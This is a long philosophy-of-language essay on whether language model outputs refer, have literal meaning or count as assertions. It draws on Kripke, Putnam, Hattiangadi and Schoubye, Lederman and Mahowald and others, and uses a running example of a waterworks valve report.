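Researchers can investigate how much of the structure of human concepts models pick up because the numbers that represent a token work like the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, connects this representation with an old idea in linguistics that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Attention moves the point depending on the context, so "play" has one position in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

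One way to compare a model with people is to measure the distance between each pair of words in the model and ask people to rate how similar the two words are. Ten colour words make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), which gives 45 distances to compare with 45 ratings.

Piantadosi and Hill collected results on such structure up to 2022. A 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained only on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour. In the same year, Patel and Pavlick found that models could line up their own structure with the real one after seeing a few examples linking words to what they stand for. Grand and colleagues showed that word representations capture scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous. Better models matched human data more closely, and the networks trained on the most text also best accounted for activity in brain scans.

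Work on translation provides more striking evidence. In 2017, Lample and colleagues aligned the word representations of different languages well enough to translate between them, without telling the program which words corresponded. This could work only if the languages had similar structures, and if those structures were irregular enough that one alignment fit better than the rest. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding.

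Text also leaves things out. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs as a case where words and things may have different distributions, presumably because writers rarely say how many legs a dog has. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on text and other data match human judgements better than models trained on text alone. They add that even the models with the additional data could not simulate how their own actions would affect their surroundings, which matters for concepts such as turning a stiff valve.

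A close match is good evidence that a model's inner roles resemble ours, but distances between words can't by themselves determine what the words are about. Suppose "freezing", "cold", "warm" and "hot" lie at equal intervals along a line. If we reverse the line, every distance stays the same, so we can't tell from the distances which end is hot. Most real vocabulary is less symmetrical, which may be why Patel and Pavlick's models needed so few examples. But the researchers had to supply those examples from outside the structure.

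Even an irregular structure matches colours only because someone chose to compare it with colours. By Newman's argument, one could define a relation among enough tins of paint, or enough towns, that fits the structure equally well. Colours are the right comparison because the words came from people who were talking about colours when they wrote the training text.

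## Do a model's words refer because people's words do?

The people who wrote about colours and valves in the training text were referring to them. Perhaps a model's words refer to the same things simply because the model got the words from people. Philosophers developed this kind of account long before language models existed, to explain how people can refer to things they know almost nothing about.

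### How a name travels

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student called Luke who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads an article consisting only of the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. This is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. If Luke's word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his information, it would refer to Gödel, and the text would be true. So the word must refer to Peano, although Luke knows almost nothing true about him.

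In Saul Kripke's explanation, somebody gives a person a name, and other speakers pick it up and pass it on in a chain. Luke's chain runs back through the article to Peano, and Luke doesn't need to know how. If everyone who knew Peano had called him "Georg Kreisel", and people had only started calling him "Peano" later, Luke would probably be wrong about the name's history, but his word would still refer to the same man.

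Putnam added a division of linguistic labour. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is false. Their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. Burge argued that deference affects thoughts as well. In his best-known example, a man tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the man accepts the correction. So he had a false belief about arthritis all along, rather than a true belief about some wider ailment of his own. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out in *Technohybridism* (2026) that if Putnam and Burge are right, many of the facts that determine meaning are facts about a community.

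### Letters with a history

Bender and Koller's octopus learns only from strings of symbols, as does a model trained on text. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that it matters where the symbols came from. They contrast Luke's text with a trail of ants at a picnic that happens to look like the same sentence. The trail doesn't refer to Peano, because its shape has no connection with him. Training texts are connected to what they describe, since they are "forms with particular histories of referential use". Such a history lets Luke refer to Peano even though he doesn't know it, and perhaps it can do the same for a model.

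Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. A chain connects members of a linguistic community, and it is unclear whether a model is a member. They think models are more like Luke than like the ants, because models use language and interact in ordinary ways. Membership may also require drawing the right inferences, such as "This is a tree" from "This is an elm", which shouldn't be hard for a system that specialises in connections between words.

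They also describe Izzy, who grows up alone in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he gradually learned to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber. His case suggests that a member of the community can refer to things without ever seeing or touching them. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so his case doesn't suggest that something without wants can be a member.

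The evidence about interaction also concerns models in conversation, not weights alone. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models as such. If he is right, even a model's "Peano" refers only once someone has put the model to a suitable use.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever wanted a theory that didn't assume a human speaker. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* proposes that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. If most of a model's information under "Peano" comes from Peano's life and work, the name refers to him, even if some of it is false. This could give a different result from Kripke's chain in Luke's case, because all of his information is about a proof and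 arguably comes from Gödel.

Liapis and Panagopoulos group Grindrod's account with Cappelen and Dever's because both allow a model's output to have content even if the model has no mental states. Grindrod starts from two theories of language instead of theories of mind. The first is Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some people know the bearer personally and others only pick up the name from those who do. A model would belong to the second group. The second theory is Millikan's view that words have proper functions. People have kept using "valve" because it helps them communicate about valves, so the word had that function before anyone trained a model on it. On this view, the word can be about valves when a model produces it, even if training gave no such function to the model's internal states.

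### An aardvark called Napoleon

To continue one of Kripke's chains, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you haven't continued the emperor's chain. A model may have no intentions, so it may not be able to continue a chain.

Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention must be very slight, since children refer to things without being able to say anything coherent about reference. They leave open whether a model could have it. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model doesn't need it. Kripke's condition is meant to ensure that later uses of a name continue earlier ones. People are free to start a new use, so continuity depends on their intentions. Koch thinks a model's design ensures continuity instead, because developers build it to apply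 words as its training texts do.

Koch claimed that models use words in "just the same way" as people. Green objects, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, that models learn words as points in a space of numbers, and that a system that can't see can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch's reply, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, seems sufficient. He says he meant only that models continue the same naming practices, by whatever mechanism, and adds that Kripke's theory never required speakers to recognise the things they name.

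Koch's claim has another limit, because continuity with the training text is only a default that a conversation can override. If a user writes "Let's call the pump Napoleon", the model will then use "Napoleon" for the pump, because developers also train models to follow instructions.

Green's own argument relies on J. L. Austin's idea of a "phatic act" rather than on chains. A phatic act is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "The dog barks", without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings. His argument covers words such as "every" and "not", which nobody introduced by naming something.

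Koch objects that a phatic act also requires an intention to produce words of the language. An English speaker whose cough sounds exactly like "go" hasn't said "go". But a cough isn't sensitive to grammar, so Green's condition already excludes it. A bigger problem for Green is that two languages could have the same grammar and words but give the words different meanings, so sensitivity to grammar can't determine which language someone is using. When Green repeats the sentence, it is Swahili because he got it from Swahili speakers, and a model's output is English for a similar reason. So his account also seems to need something like a chain.

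Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names are connected to the chains of use behind people's names, but he still thinks its outputs can be true or false. He bases this on the intentions behind the system's design.

### One name, many people

Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a difficulty about shared names. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of the training text containing that name, then Cappelen and Dever's principle implies that a model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a model has only one encoding for the name.

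A language model first represents an ambiguous word with the same numbers whatever its sense, and attention then adjusts those numbers to the context. Mandelkern and Linzen use this to deal with "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could be a fruit or a bird. They cite a 2019 study in which representations of an ambiguous word in the language model BERT clustered by sense. Green says something similar about "Aristotle", which can refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. In a sentence that mentions Jackie Onassis, the name probably refers to the magnate. If nothing in the context favours either man, Green accepts that there may be no fact about which one the name refers to, as sometimes happens when people speak.

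Context can pick out one of the people the model read about in training, but the man waiting for his credit score is probably not among them. The bank's record connects the message to him, and the model receives that record only when the bank uses the model. Cappelen and Dever's principle, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote it, covers only information from training, but it needs to cover information from use as well.

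### Libraries and photocopiers

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald consider a view they associate with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that models are a technology for passing on what people have written. A library or a printing press does this without beliefs or intentions. If a faulty photocopier copies a page about Shakespeare by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Unlike a photocopier, though, a model writes new sentences.

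Lederman and Mahowald use simpler programs to explain how a new sentence could inherit meaning. One program copies single words at random from a body of text. Each word keeps its meaning, as it would on a photocopy. But if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because nothing in the process connects the words to each other.

Another program takes a sentence and replaces each name with a random name from its data. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which perhaps nobody has ever written. Lederman and Mahowald count this as meaningful, though false, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

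Preserving grammar isn't always enough, as they show with "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". They suggest that the relevant property is *intelligibility*, meaning that someone could understand the sentence by the conventions of English. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a model seems to pass on what holds a sentence together as well as the individual words. It doesn't matter that some of the model's tokens are only parts of words, just as a photocopier still copies words even though it responds to ink.

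Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, but they think models fail Lederman and Mahowald's own test. If people had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and their texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on those texts would have had the same weights and produced the same sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive to the statistics of a text but not to its intelligibility.

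Hattiangadi and Schoubye are probably right that the model would be the same. But speakers of English* can understand one another, so the test changes what the sentences mean but not whether anyone can understand them. A photocopier would fail the test too, since it would make the same copy of a page whichever language the author spoke. They could fairly reply that a photocopier preserves its input while a model rearranges it, but that is a separate argument from the test.

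The test does show that inherited meaning isn't in the weights. A file trained on English and an identical file trained on English* would produce the same sentences with different meanings. No internalist can accept that identical files could differ in this way. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Noam Chomsky, perhaps the best-known internalist, holds that the meanings of public words are projections of the meanings in each speaker's private language. If he is right, a chain of public use may contain no meaning for a model to inherit. Baggio and Murphy also reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position.

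An internalist still has to explain why Luke's text is false when the information in his head fits Gödel. One could answer that Luke himself refers to Peano, but the word doesn't. A model's word would then have no referent either, unless the model itself can refer to things.

### Marion Starlight

New names are harder to explain by comparing models to libraries. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", apparently Robespierre, who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The task required a name that no training text had used for him, so its reference can't be copied. In another of their examples, a model makes a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes them. Nobody could have referred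 to those parts before the model made them.

If models have no intentions, perhaps these names refer because of someone else's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald find a problem with each candidate they consider.

- The people who rank answers in post-training might supply the intentions. But models without post-training could probably do the task well enough.
- A model's creators might supply them, as a thermometer's maker ensures that its readings refer to temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But one team could build a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything. This is also a difficulty for Wheeler.
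- The user might supply them. But a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader might supply them, as Cappelen and Dever propose, if the reader can gain knowledge from the text. But suppose that a species of frog evolved to croak before wet weather with a sound like "rain". People could learn about the weather from the frogs, but the croak wouldn't be an English word.

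The problem disappears if the model itself intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald point out that attributing this intention to the model follows naturally from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The explanation must be accurate, apply in many circumstances and be easy to use, but the system doesn't have to be conscious. They also have some sympathy for the view that the new names don't refer but their account holds for everything else a model writes.

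A simpler solution may be that "Marion Starlight" gets its reference from its description, which consists mostly of old words. The detective in Lewis's example could introduce new names this way because his other words already referred to something. Kripke would object that a description can fix a name's reference only if someone intends it to. But English has conventions for introducing names, and GPT-4's reply follows them. If a model can inherit the structure of a sentence from its training text, perhaps it can inherit these conventions too. The reference would still depend on the conversation, because the same weights could produce another conversation in which "Marion Starlight" refers to Marie Curie.

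### Which valve?

At the waterworks, in the simulator and in the play, the model's words "valve" and "closed" have the same history of human use. The engineer's line makes sense to an audience only because "valve" has its ordinary meaning. So the meaning that general words like these inherit is largely independent of where the model is deployed. Readers may still need the setting to tell which ordinary meaning applies, since "valve" can also mean part of a heart or, in British English, a vacuum tube.

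The meanings of general words can also change after a model is trained. Green notes that "beg the question" once meant only "assume a premise that is up for debate", but so many people misused it that it now also means "raise the question". If the meaning of "valve" changed like this, a frozen model would go on using the word as before. The model's word would keep the old meaning if a model is like an old book, but might take on the new one if a model is a member of the community. Models can also cause such changes. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that people used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, so text from models is becoming part of the history of people's words.

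Training can't settle which valve "the valve" refers to, since the training text probably never mentioned this plant. If the model writes "closed now", the setting determines whether "now" means the time of the sensor reading or the time when the operator sees the screen. "Here" would mean the waterworks, even if the model runs on chips in another country. Green adds that "The metal is not warm enough" has no definite content until we know whether people want to keep a plate of food warm or to work iron. He expects a model's users to settle such things. They may also need to settle what "closed" means, since a valve that lets a trickle through might count as closed to a gardener but not to a crew about to enter the pipe.

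Suppose the plant's engineers label the valve "V-12" on a drawing, and the sensor's software includes that label in the text it sends to the model. When the model outputs "V-12 is closed," a chain of the form Kripke described connects its word "V-12" to the drawing. That chain exists only because of the deployment.

In the simulator, the model receives the same label. If the programmers copied it from the drawing and still meant the plant's valve, the report is false, because that valve is open. If they reused the label as a new name for a simulated valve, the report is about the simulated valve and is true.

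The same question applies to the play. If the operator asked for a sketch about this plant, "V-12" in the engineer's line may refer to the real valve, just as "London" in a novel can refer to the real city. If the operator asked for a play about an imaginary waterworks and the model made up the label, the engineer is talking about a valve that exists only in the play.

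## Must someone mean the words?

What "V-12" refers to in the simulator depends on which valve the programmers meant. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that any words depend on intentions in a similar way. They have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and the paper argues that language models never have them. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, "The valve is closed" has no literal meaning at the waterworks, in the simulator or in the play.

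### The argument from "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. Suppose Sita thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to be talking about the baseball bat, which would make her remark true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her remark false. If that judgment is right, her intention determined which "bat" she used, even though her listeners had no good reason to think she meant the animal.

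They think the same holds for grammar and context. After "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other five-year-olds but not compared with people in general. In each case, they say, only the speaker's intention can determine the reading.

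These examples show at most that *ambiguous* words need an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all other words need one too, because the same sounds and marks could belong to any number of possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so Sita has to intend to speak one kind of English or the other. Her intention isn't enough by itself, since she can't use the sentence to talk about a car to Canadians who have no chance of understanding her. But without the intention, they say, nothing connects her sounds with one set of conventions instead of another.

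A speaker's intentions can be *implicit*, so she doesn't have to think about conventions each time she speaks. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she intends the animal if her concept of the animal is what leads her to say "bat". A small child can have an intention like this without knowing what a convention is.

The doctor who pointed at Room 9 seems to be a counterexample, because on Stone and Stojnić's reading his words referred to a different patient from the one he had in mind. But both judgements could be right if the speaker's intention determines which word is used, as it does for Sita, while pointing and other features of the occasion determine what the word refers to.

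The intention also may not have to come from whoever produced the marks. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, quotes a case from Herman Cappelen, who imagines finding a piece of writing on the ground and using it to ask people for a quarter. If he later learned that spilled ink had made the marks by accident, he would still have asked for a quarter. Similarly, the engineers at the waterworks could supply the intention that the reports be in English and about the plant, but they couldn't supply one for every word because they don't know in advance what the model will write.

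### Is there only one "bat" inside a model?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other premise is that models lack even implicit intentions. One reason they give is that tokens are often not units of meaning. Another is that "bat" gets the same vector (the list of numbers that represents it) whether it refers to an animal or a piece of equipment, so nothing in the model can correspond to meaning one and not the other. They add that the same kind of network can process brain scans or proteins, and that nothing available to the network indicates whether its vectors stand for language.

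The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector the model starts with. Attention then adjusts that vector to the context, as in Mandelkern and Linzen's example of "kiwi", which can mean the fruit or the bird. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, illustrates the mechanism with "The cat sat on the mat because it was comfortable", and says a model learns to connect "it" with the cat. Many readers would say that the mat was comfortable. The example is a good one because the sentence has two plausible readings, and something inside the model can favour one of them.

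Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection between an inner representation and behaviour. If a model has one state for the animal and another for the equipment, and the first makes it write about wings and caves, it has something very close to what they say Sita has. They could object that we can interpret this state in countless ways too, but that objection is about representation in general and applies equally to brains. The blog essay *Denotation Without Answerability*, by anotherpanacea, points out that a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them.

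There is also some evidence of states that guide what a model does. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) describe work by Todd and colleagues on "function vectors", compact internal states that represent a task, such as translating English into Spanish or finding a word's opposite. By changing these states, the researchers could make a model start or stop doing the task across many different texts. Williams and Bayne suggest that the states play part of the role of an intention. That seems right, but the intention would be to do a task such as translating, which is different from intending to say something in particular, such as that a certain valve is closed.

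Murray Shanahan and his colleagues describe a guessing game which suggests that a model may have no particular message in mind. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and finally asks what it was. If the person regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A human player would normally have chosen the object at the start.

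Random sampling raises a similar problem. Suppose that, for one sensor reading, the network gives "closed" a probability of 0.98 and "open" a probability of 0.02. If the program samples at these probabilities, about one report in fifty will be "The valve is open", although the network's states before the choice are the same every time. No state in the network meant "open" beforehand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast this with Sita, who may also have several ways to answer a question, but they all express the same belief. An engineer could remove this difference by making the program always pick the most probable token.

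So Hattiangadi and Schoubye haven't shown that models lack the ability to separate two senses of a word. They have a stronger case if they mean that a model doesn't first decide on a message and then look for words to express it, but their argument from "bat" requires only the ability to separate senses.

### Meaning by pretence

People learn a lot from the outputs, which is surprising if the outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explanation is that readers give the outputs *ersatz* meaning by pretending, in effect, that a competent English speaker produced them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." She takes "bat" to refer to the animal because the answer is relevant and likely to teach her something only if it does. A reader who thought of baseball bats would be choosing a less useful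 reading, but on their account she wouldn't strictly have misunderstood the answer, because it has no meaning of its own.

This view is hard to accept in the waterworks case. If an operator reads "The valve is closed" as meaning that visitors can't see the valve today, her supervisor will say she has misunderstood the report. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that she has only chosen an unhelpful pretence. But her reading is unhelpful because the plant uses such reports to say whether valves are shut, and that use isn't a pretence.

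### What it takes to assert something

Even if the report has a literal meaning, it doesn't follow that anyone has asserted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what makes an utterance an assertion from the signs that let listeners recognise it as one, such as the indicative mood. "The valve is closed" is in the indicative in all three valve cases, so we can't tell from the grammar which of them, if any, are assertions.

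Some philosophers explain assertion by what goes on in the speaker's mind. In 1957, Paul Grice argued that people who mean something by their words have a *communicative intention*, which has several layers. As Leighton sets it out, the speaker intends

- that the audience form a belief or respond in some other way
- that the audience recognise this intention
- that recognising it be part of the reason why they respond.

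Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre to get people out has such an intention, but someone who shouts it because of a nervous tic doesn't, even if the audience runs for the exits. Language models probably don't have intentions this complicated. But as Leighton notes, we understand a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want", and she probably doesn't have them either.

A simpler requirement is that the speaker be able to believe or disbelieve what she says. She need not actually believe it, since liars assert things they don't believe. Williams and Bayne think models have states somewhat like beliefs. They cite a 2024 study in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the models' activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false.

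The link between assertion and belief explains why it sounds absurd to say "The valve is closed, but I don't believe that." The sentence could be true, since a valve can close without anyone noticing. But when you assert the first half, you present yourself as believing it, and in the second half you deny that you do. This is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The absurdity disappears if you are only reading the sentence aloud.

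Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models could distinguish sincerely saying a sentence from reading it aloud. In one version, they told each model that Robin had sincerely said a sentence such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether it made sense. In another, a teacher had asked Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment. The models answered "yes" more often in the classroom version, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 points when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the two versions differed by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

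The models mostly distinguished asserting from reading aloud, but they didn't seem to do it by thinking about Robin. When Zheng and colleagues asked them what a speaker could say in various states of mind, and separately what state of mind a speaker could be in when she said various things, the two sets of answers didn't match. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, which suggests that they were recalling a well-known puzzle. The experiment tested only how models judge Robin's words, so it doesn't show whether a model is ever in Robin's position.

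### Who answers for a mistake?

Other philosophers think the most important feature of an assertion is what it commits the speaker to. A person who asserts something should be ready to defend it, and to withdraw it if it proves wrong. Chatbots often do both when a user challenges them. But Schlangen (2025) argues that breaking a commitment must be able to have consequences, even if only that someone gets annoyed.

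Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say in *AI assertion* that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think a base model fails the first requirement because its training rewards only prediction. A model that developers have trained further to be correct may meet that requirement, but still fails the second.

As Williams and Bayne explain, a sanction in Butlin and Viebahn's sense requires that people keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and post-training may make it sensitive to their judgements, since those judgements change its weights. But Butlin and Viebahn object that losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, because there is little reason to think that current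 chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

They support this condition with the example of a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press its complaints button. People keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to complaints, but it would be strange to say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. By this standard, a company that retrains its model after a false report about a valve hasn't sanctioned the model either.

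Williams and Bayne draw a different conclusion from the same facts. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today may not fully understand the word, and losing credibility isn't really bad for her. They call this *proto-assertion*, which has only some of the features of assertion or has them only partly, and they think chatbots are proto-asserters too. They recognise that the thermometer might then count as one. But a chatbot can explain its answers, retract them, ask questions and play games, so it resembles a speaker in many ways the thermometer doesn't.

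Leighton thinks a chatbot differs from a responsible speaker in kind, not degree. A chatbot is *sensitive* to the norms of conversation, because it adjusts when someone points out an error, but it isn't *responsible* under them, because it doesn't recognise its claims as its own. If a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, it will apologise and agree, but it may make the same mistake in a new conversation.

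That last point proves less than Leighton suggests. A person who forgets every evening what she said during the day can still assert things, and can answer for them until then. His better argument is that even within one conversation, a chatbot's apology shows only that training made apologies likely at such moments. Whether or not he is right, the waterworks could not compensate an injured crew by holding the model responsible. Leighton says responsibility lies with the people who developed, deployed or used it.

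Promises depend even more directly on deployment. In speech act theory, a promise is standardly considered defective if the speaker can't do what she promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this to agents built on language models, whose deployment determines what they can do. If the waterworks model writes "I'll check the valve again in an hour", the promise might be sound if the engineers have given it a timer and access to the sensor, but it is empty if a model with the same weights has no timer.

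### Playing a part

Shanahan suggests thinking of a chatbot's persona as a role, and of the model as continuing the text as that character might. We can then say that the assistant "believes" the valve is closed without claiming that the model believes anything.

This is a useful way to talk, but it doesn't explain how the report differs from the play. A human actor has her own beliefs and can stop acting to warn the audience about a real fire. If everything a model writes belongs to some role, the assistant at the console is as much a role as the engineer on stage. The difference has to come from what people do with each role, since the operator sends a crew into the pipe because of the assistant's words, not the engineer's.

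Mallory develops a related view called fictionalism. He accepts that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but says they have meaning within a game of make-believe. The text is a prop in the game, like a dagger on stage, and the chatbot is a fictional character. It doesn't matter who or what made the prop. An actor could use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, and we could enjoy a story about three bears even if cracks in a rock happened to spell it out.

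Mallory wants to avoid saying that everyone who talks to a chatbot is deluded. His main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that if she had really believed in DOCTOR, she should have worried about switching off the computer at night. She was more likely caught up in the game, like someone who cries at a play, and wanted privacy while she typed about personal things.

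People can learn about the real world from such games. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. On this view, the operator pretends that the system has told her something, and so forms a real belief about the valve. The audience at the play, by contrast, is interested in the story for its own sake.

But Mallory treats pocket calculators in the same way, and Williams and Bayne object that his account makes a chatbot differ from a calculator only in being a more convincing prop. They think the two also differ in what they can do. Another problem is that some people aren't pretending. One operator may think a colleague types the reports, while another knows that a model writes them. Mallory accepts that the first operator would be mistaken. Yet both would read the same report and send the same crew,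 so pretence doesn't seem to explain why the report is useful.

### Who says that the valve is closed?

Even if the model doesn't assert anything, someone else might assert something through it. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the father is responsible for the request. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system writes. Williams and Bayne reply that usually nobody is in the father's position when someone chats with a general-purpose chatbot.

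The waterworks company has set up the system and told its staff to act on the reports, so it is reasonable to say that the company asserts that the valve is closed, even if no one in the office has thought about that valve all day. Butlin and Viebahn object that someone who speaks for others is only a conduit if she reads out their words. If she has some freedom in what to say, they argue, she makes her own assertions about what the others think, and so needs the abilities of any other speaker.

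No person wrote the model's sentence, and the model may not be able to assert anything itself. But a company can endorse the procedure that produces the sentences without approving each one, as a railway does when it installs an automatic sign. That endorsement covers only the job the company gave the model, so if the model added "and the mayor is a crook", the company could fairly say that this was not its view.

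The operator asserts that the valve is closed when she radios the crew, not when she reads the report. A lawyer called Lee was in a similar position when she cited a nonexistent case, *Matter of Bourguignon*, in a legal brief. According to anotherpanacea, Lee was answerable because she had put the claim forward without checking it and because, unlike a model, she had a licence that she could lose. The model's developers may also deserve blame if they trained it carelessly, but they assert nothing about this valve, which they have probably never heard of.

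In the simulator, the same text can have a different force. If an instructor is running an exercise, the company isn't telling anyone that the plant's valve is closed, although the trainee thinks the company is. If a technician has accidentally connected the plant's reporting system to the simulator, the company's endorsement still applies, so the company has made a false assertion.

In the play, nobody presents the engineer's line as true. Its words can still have their ordinary English meaning, because the audience understands them by the same conventions that readers apply to the report, and people often use meaningful sentences without asserting them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say the line has only ersatz meaning because a model wrote it, but they would say the same of the report, so their view gives no reason to treat the two differently.

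Within the story, the engineer asserts that the valve is closed. If she added "but I don't believe it", the other characters would be puzzled, though the actor could say the line without any trouble. If an operator pasted the engineer's line into the plant's log, it would become a report, and the operator would be responsible for it.

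## Is there a single right reading of what a model means?

An operator who copies "The valve is closed" into the plant's log can usually tell us what she meant. But suppose an entry from decades ago reads "V-12 off". Its writer may have meant that the valve was shut, or that it was out of service. If the writer has died, we may never learn which, even though there is a right answer.

Now suppose that crews at this plant shut a valve whenever they took it out of service, and at no other time, and that she used "off" without thinking about the difference between "shut" and "out of service". There may then be no fact about which she meant. If so, her meaning is indeterminate, and better records wouldn't change that. When people can't agree on what a model's sentence means, they may lack evidence, or the sentence may have no single right reading.

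### What does "gavagai" mean?

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that indeterminacy affects all translation. He imagined a linguist learning a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist will naturally write down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a short stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" could apply to those instead. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "same". If she translates it as "part of the same animal as", the answers will fit "rabbit part" just as well.

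Quine concluded that two linguists could write translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers would ever say, yet give incompatible translations of some sentences. Noam Chomsky objected that physicists also go beyond their evidence, so translation is no more uncertain than any other science. Quine answered that knowing every physical fact would still not settle which translation is right. That answer works only if physical facts, including facts about behaviour, are all that could make a translation right.

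Quine's alternative readings make little practical difference at the waterworks. The report might be about the valve or about the present stage in the valve's history, but it is true at exactly the same times on both readings, so the crew is equally safe either way.

### Plus and quus

In his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kripke described rival readings that eventually come apart. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit, and Kripke chose a low one to keep the arithmetic simple.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that this is a mistake, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

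- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum you have done fits both rules. If you say you were following a method, such as counting out two piles of stones and then counting them together, the sceptic can reply that by "count" you meant *quount*, which gives 5 if either pile has 57 stones or more. Kripke also objected to the answer that you were always disposed to say 125. He argued that dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. If you tend to forget to carry, some strange rule will fit your answers perfectly.

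Kripke's sceptic allows you complete knowledge of your past and claims that nothing in it makes plus the right interpretation of what you meant. So he isn't asking how you know that you meant plus.

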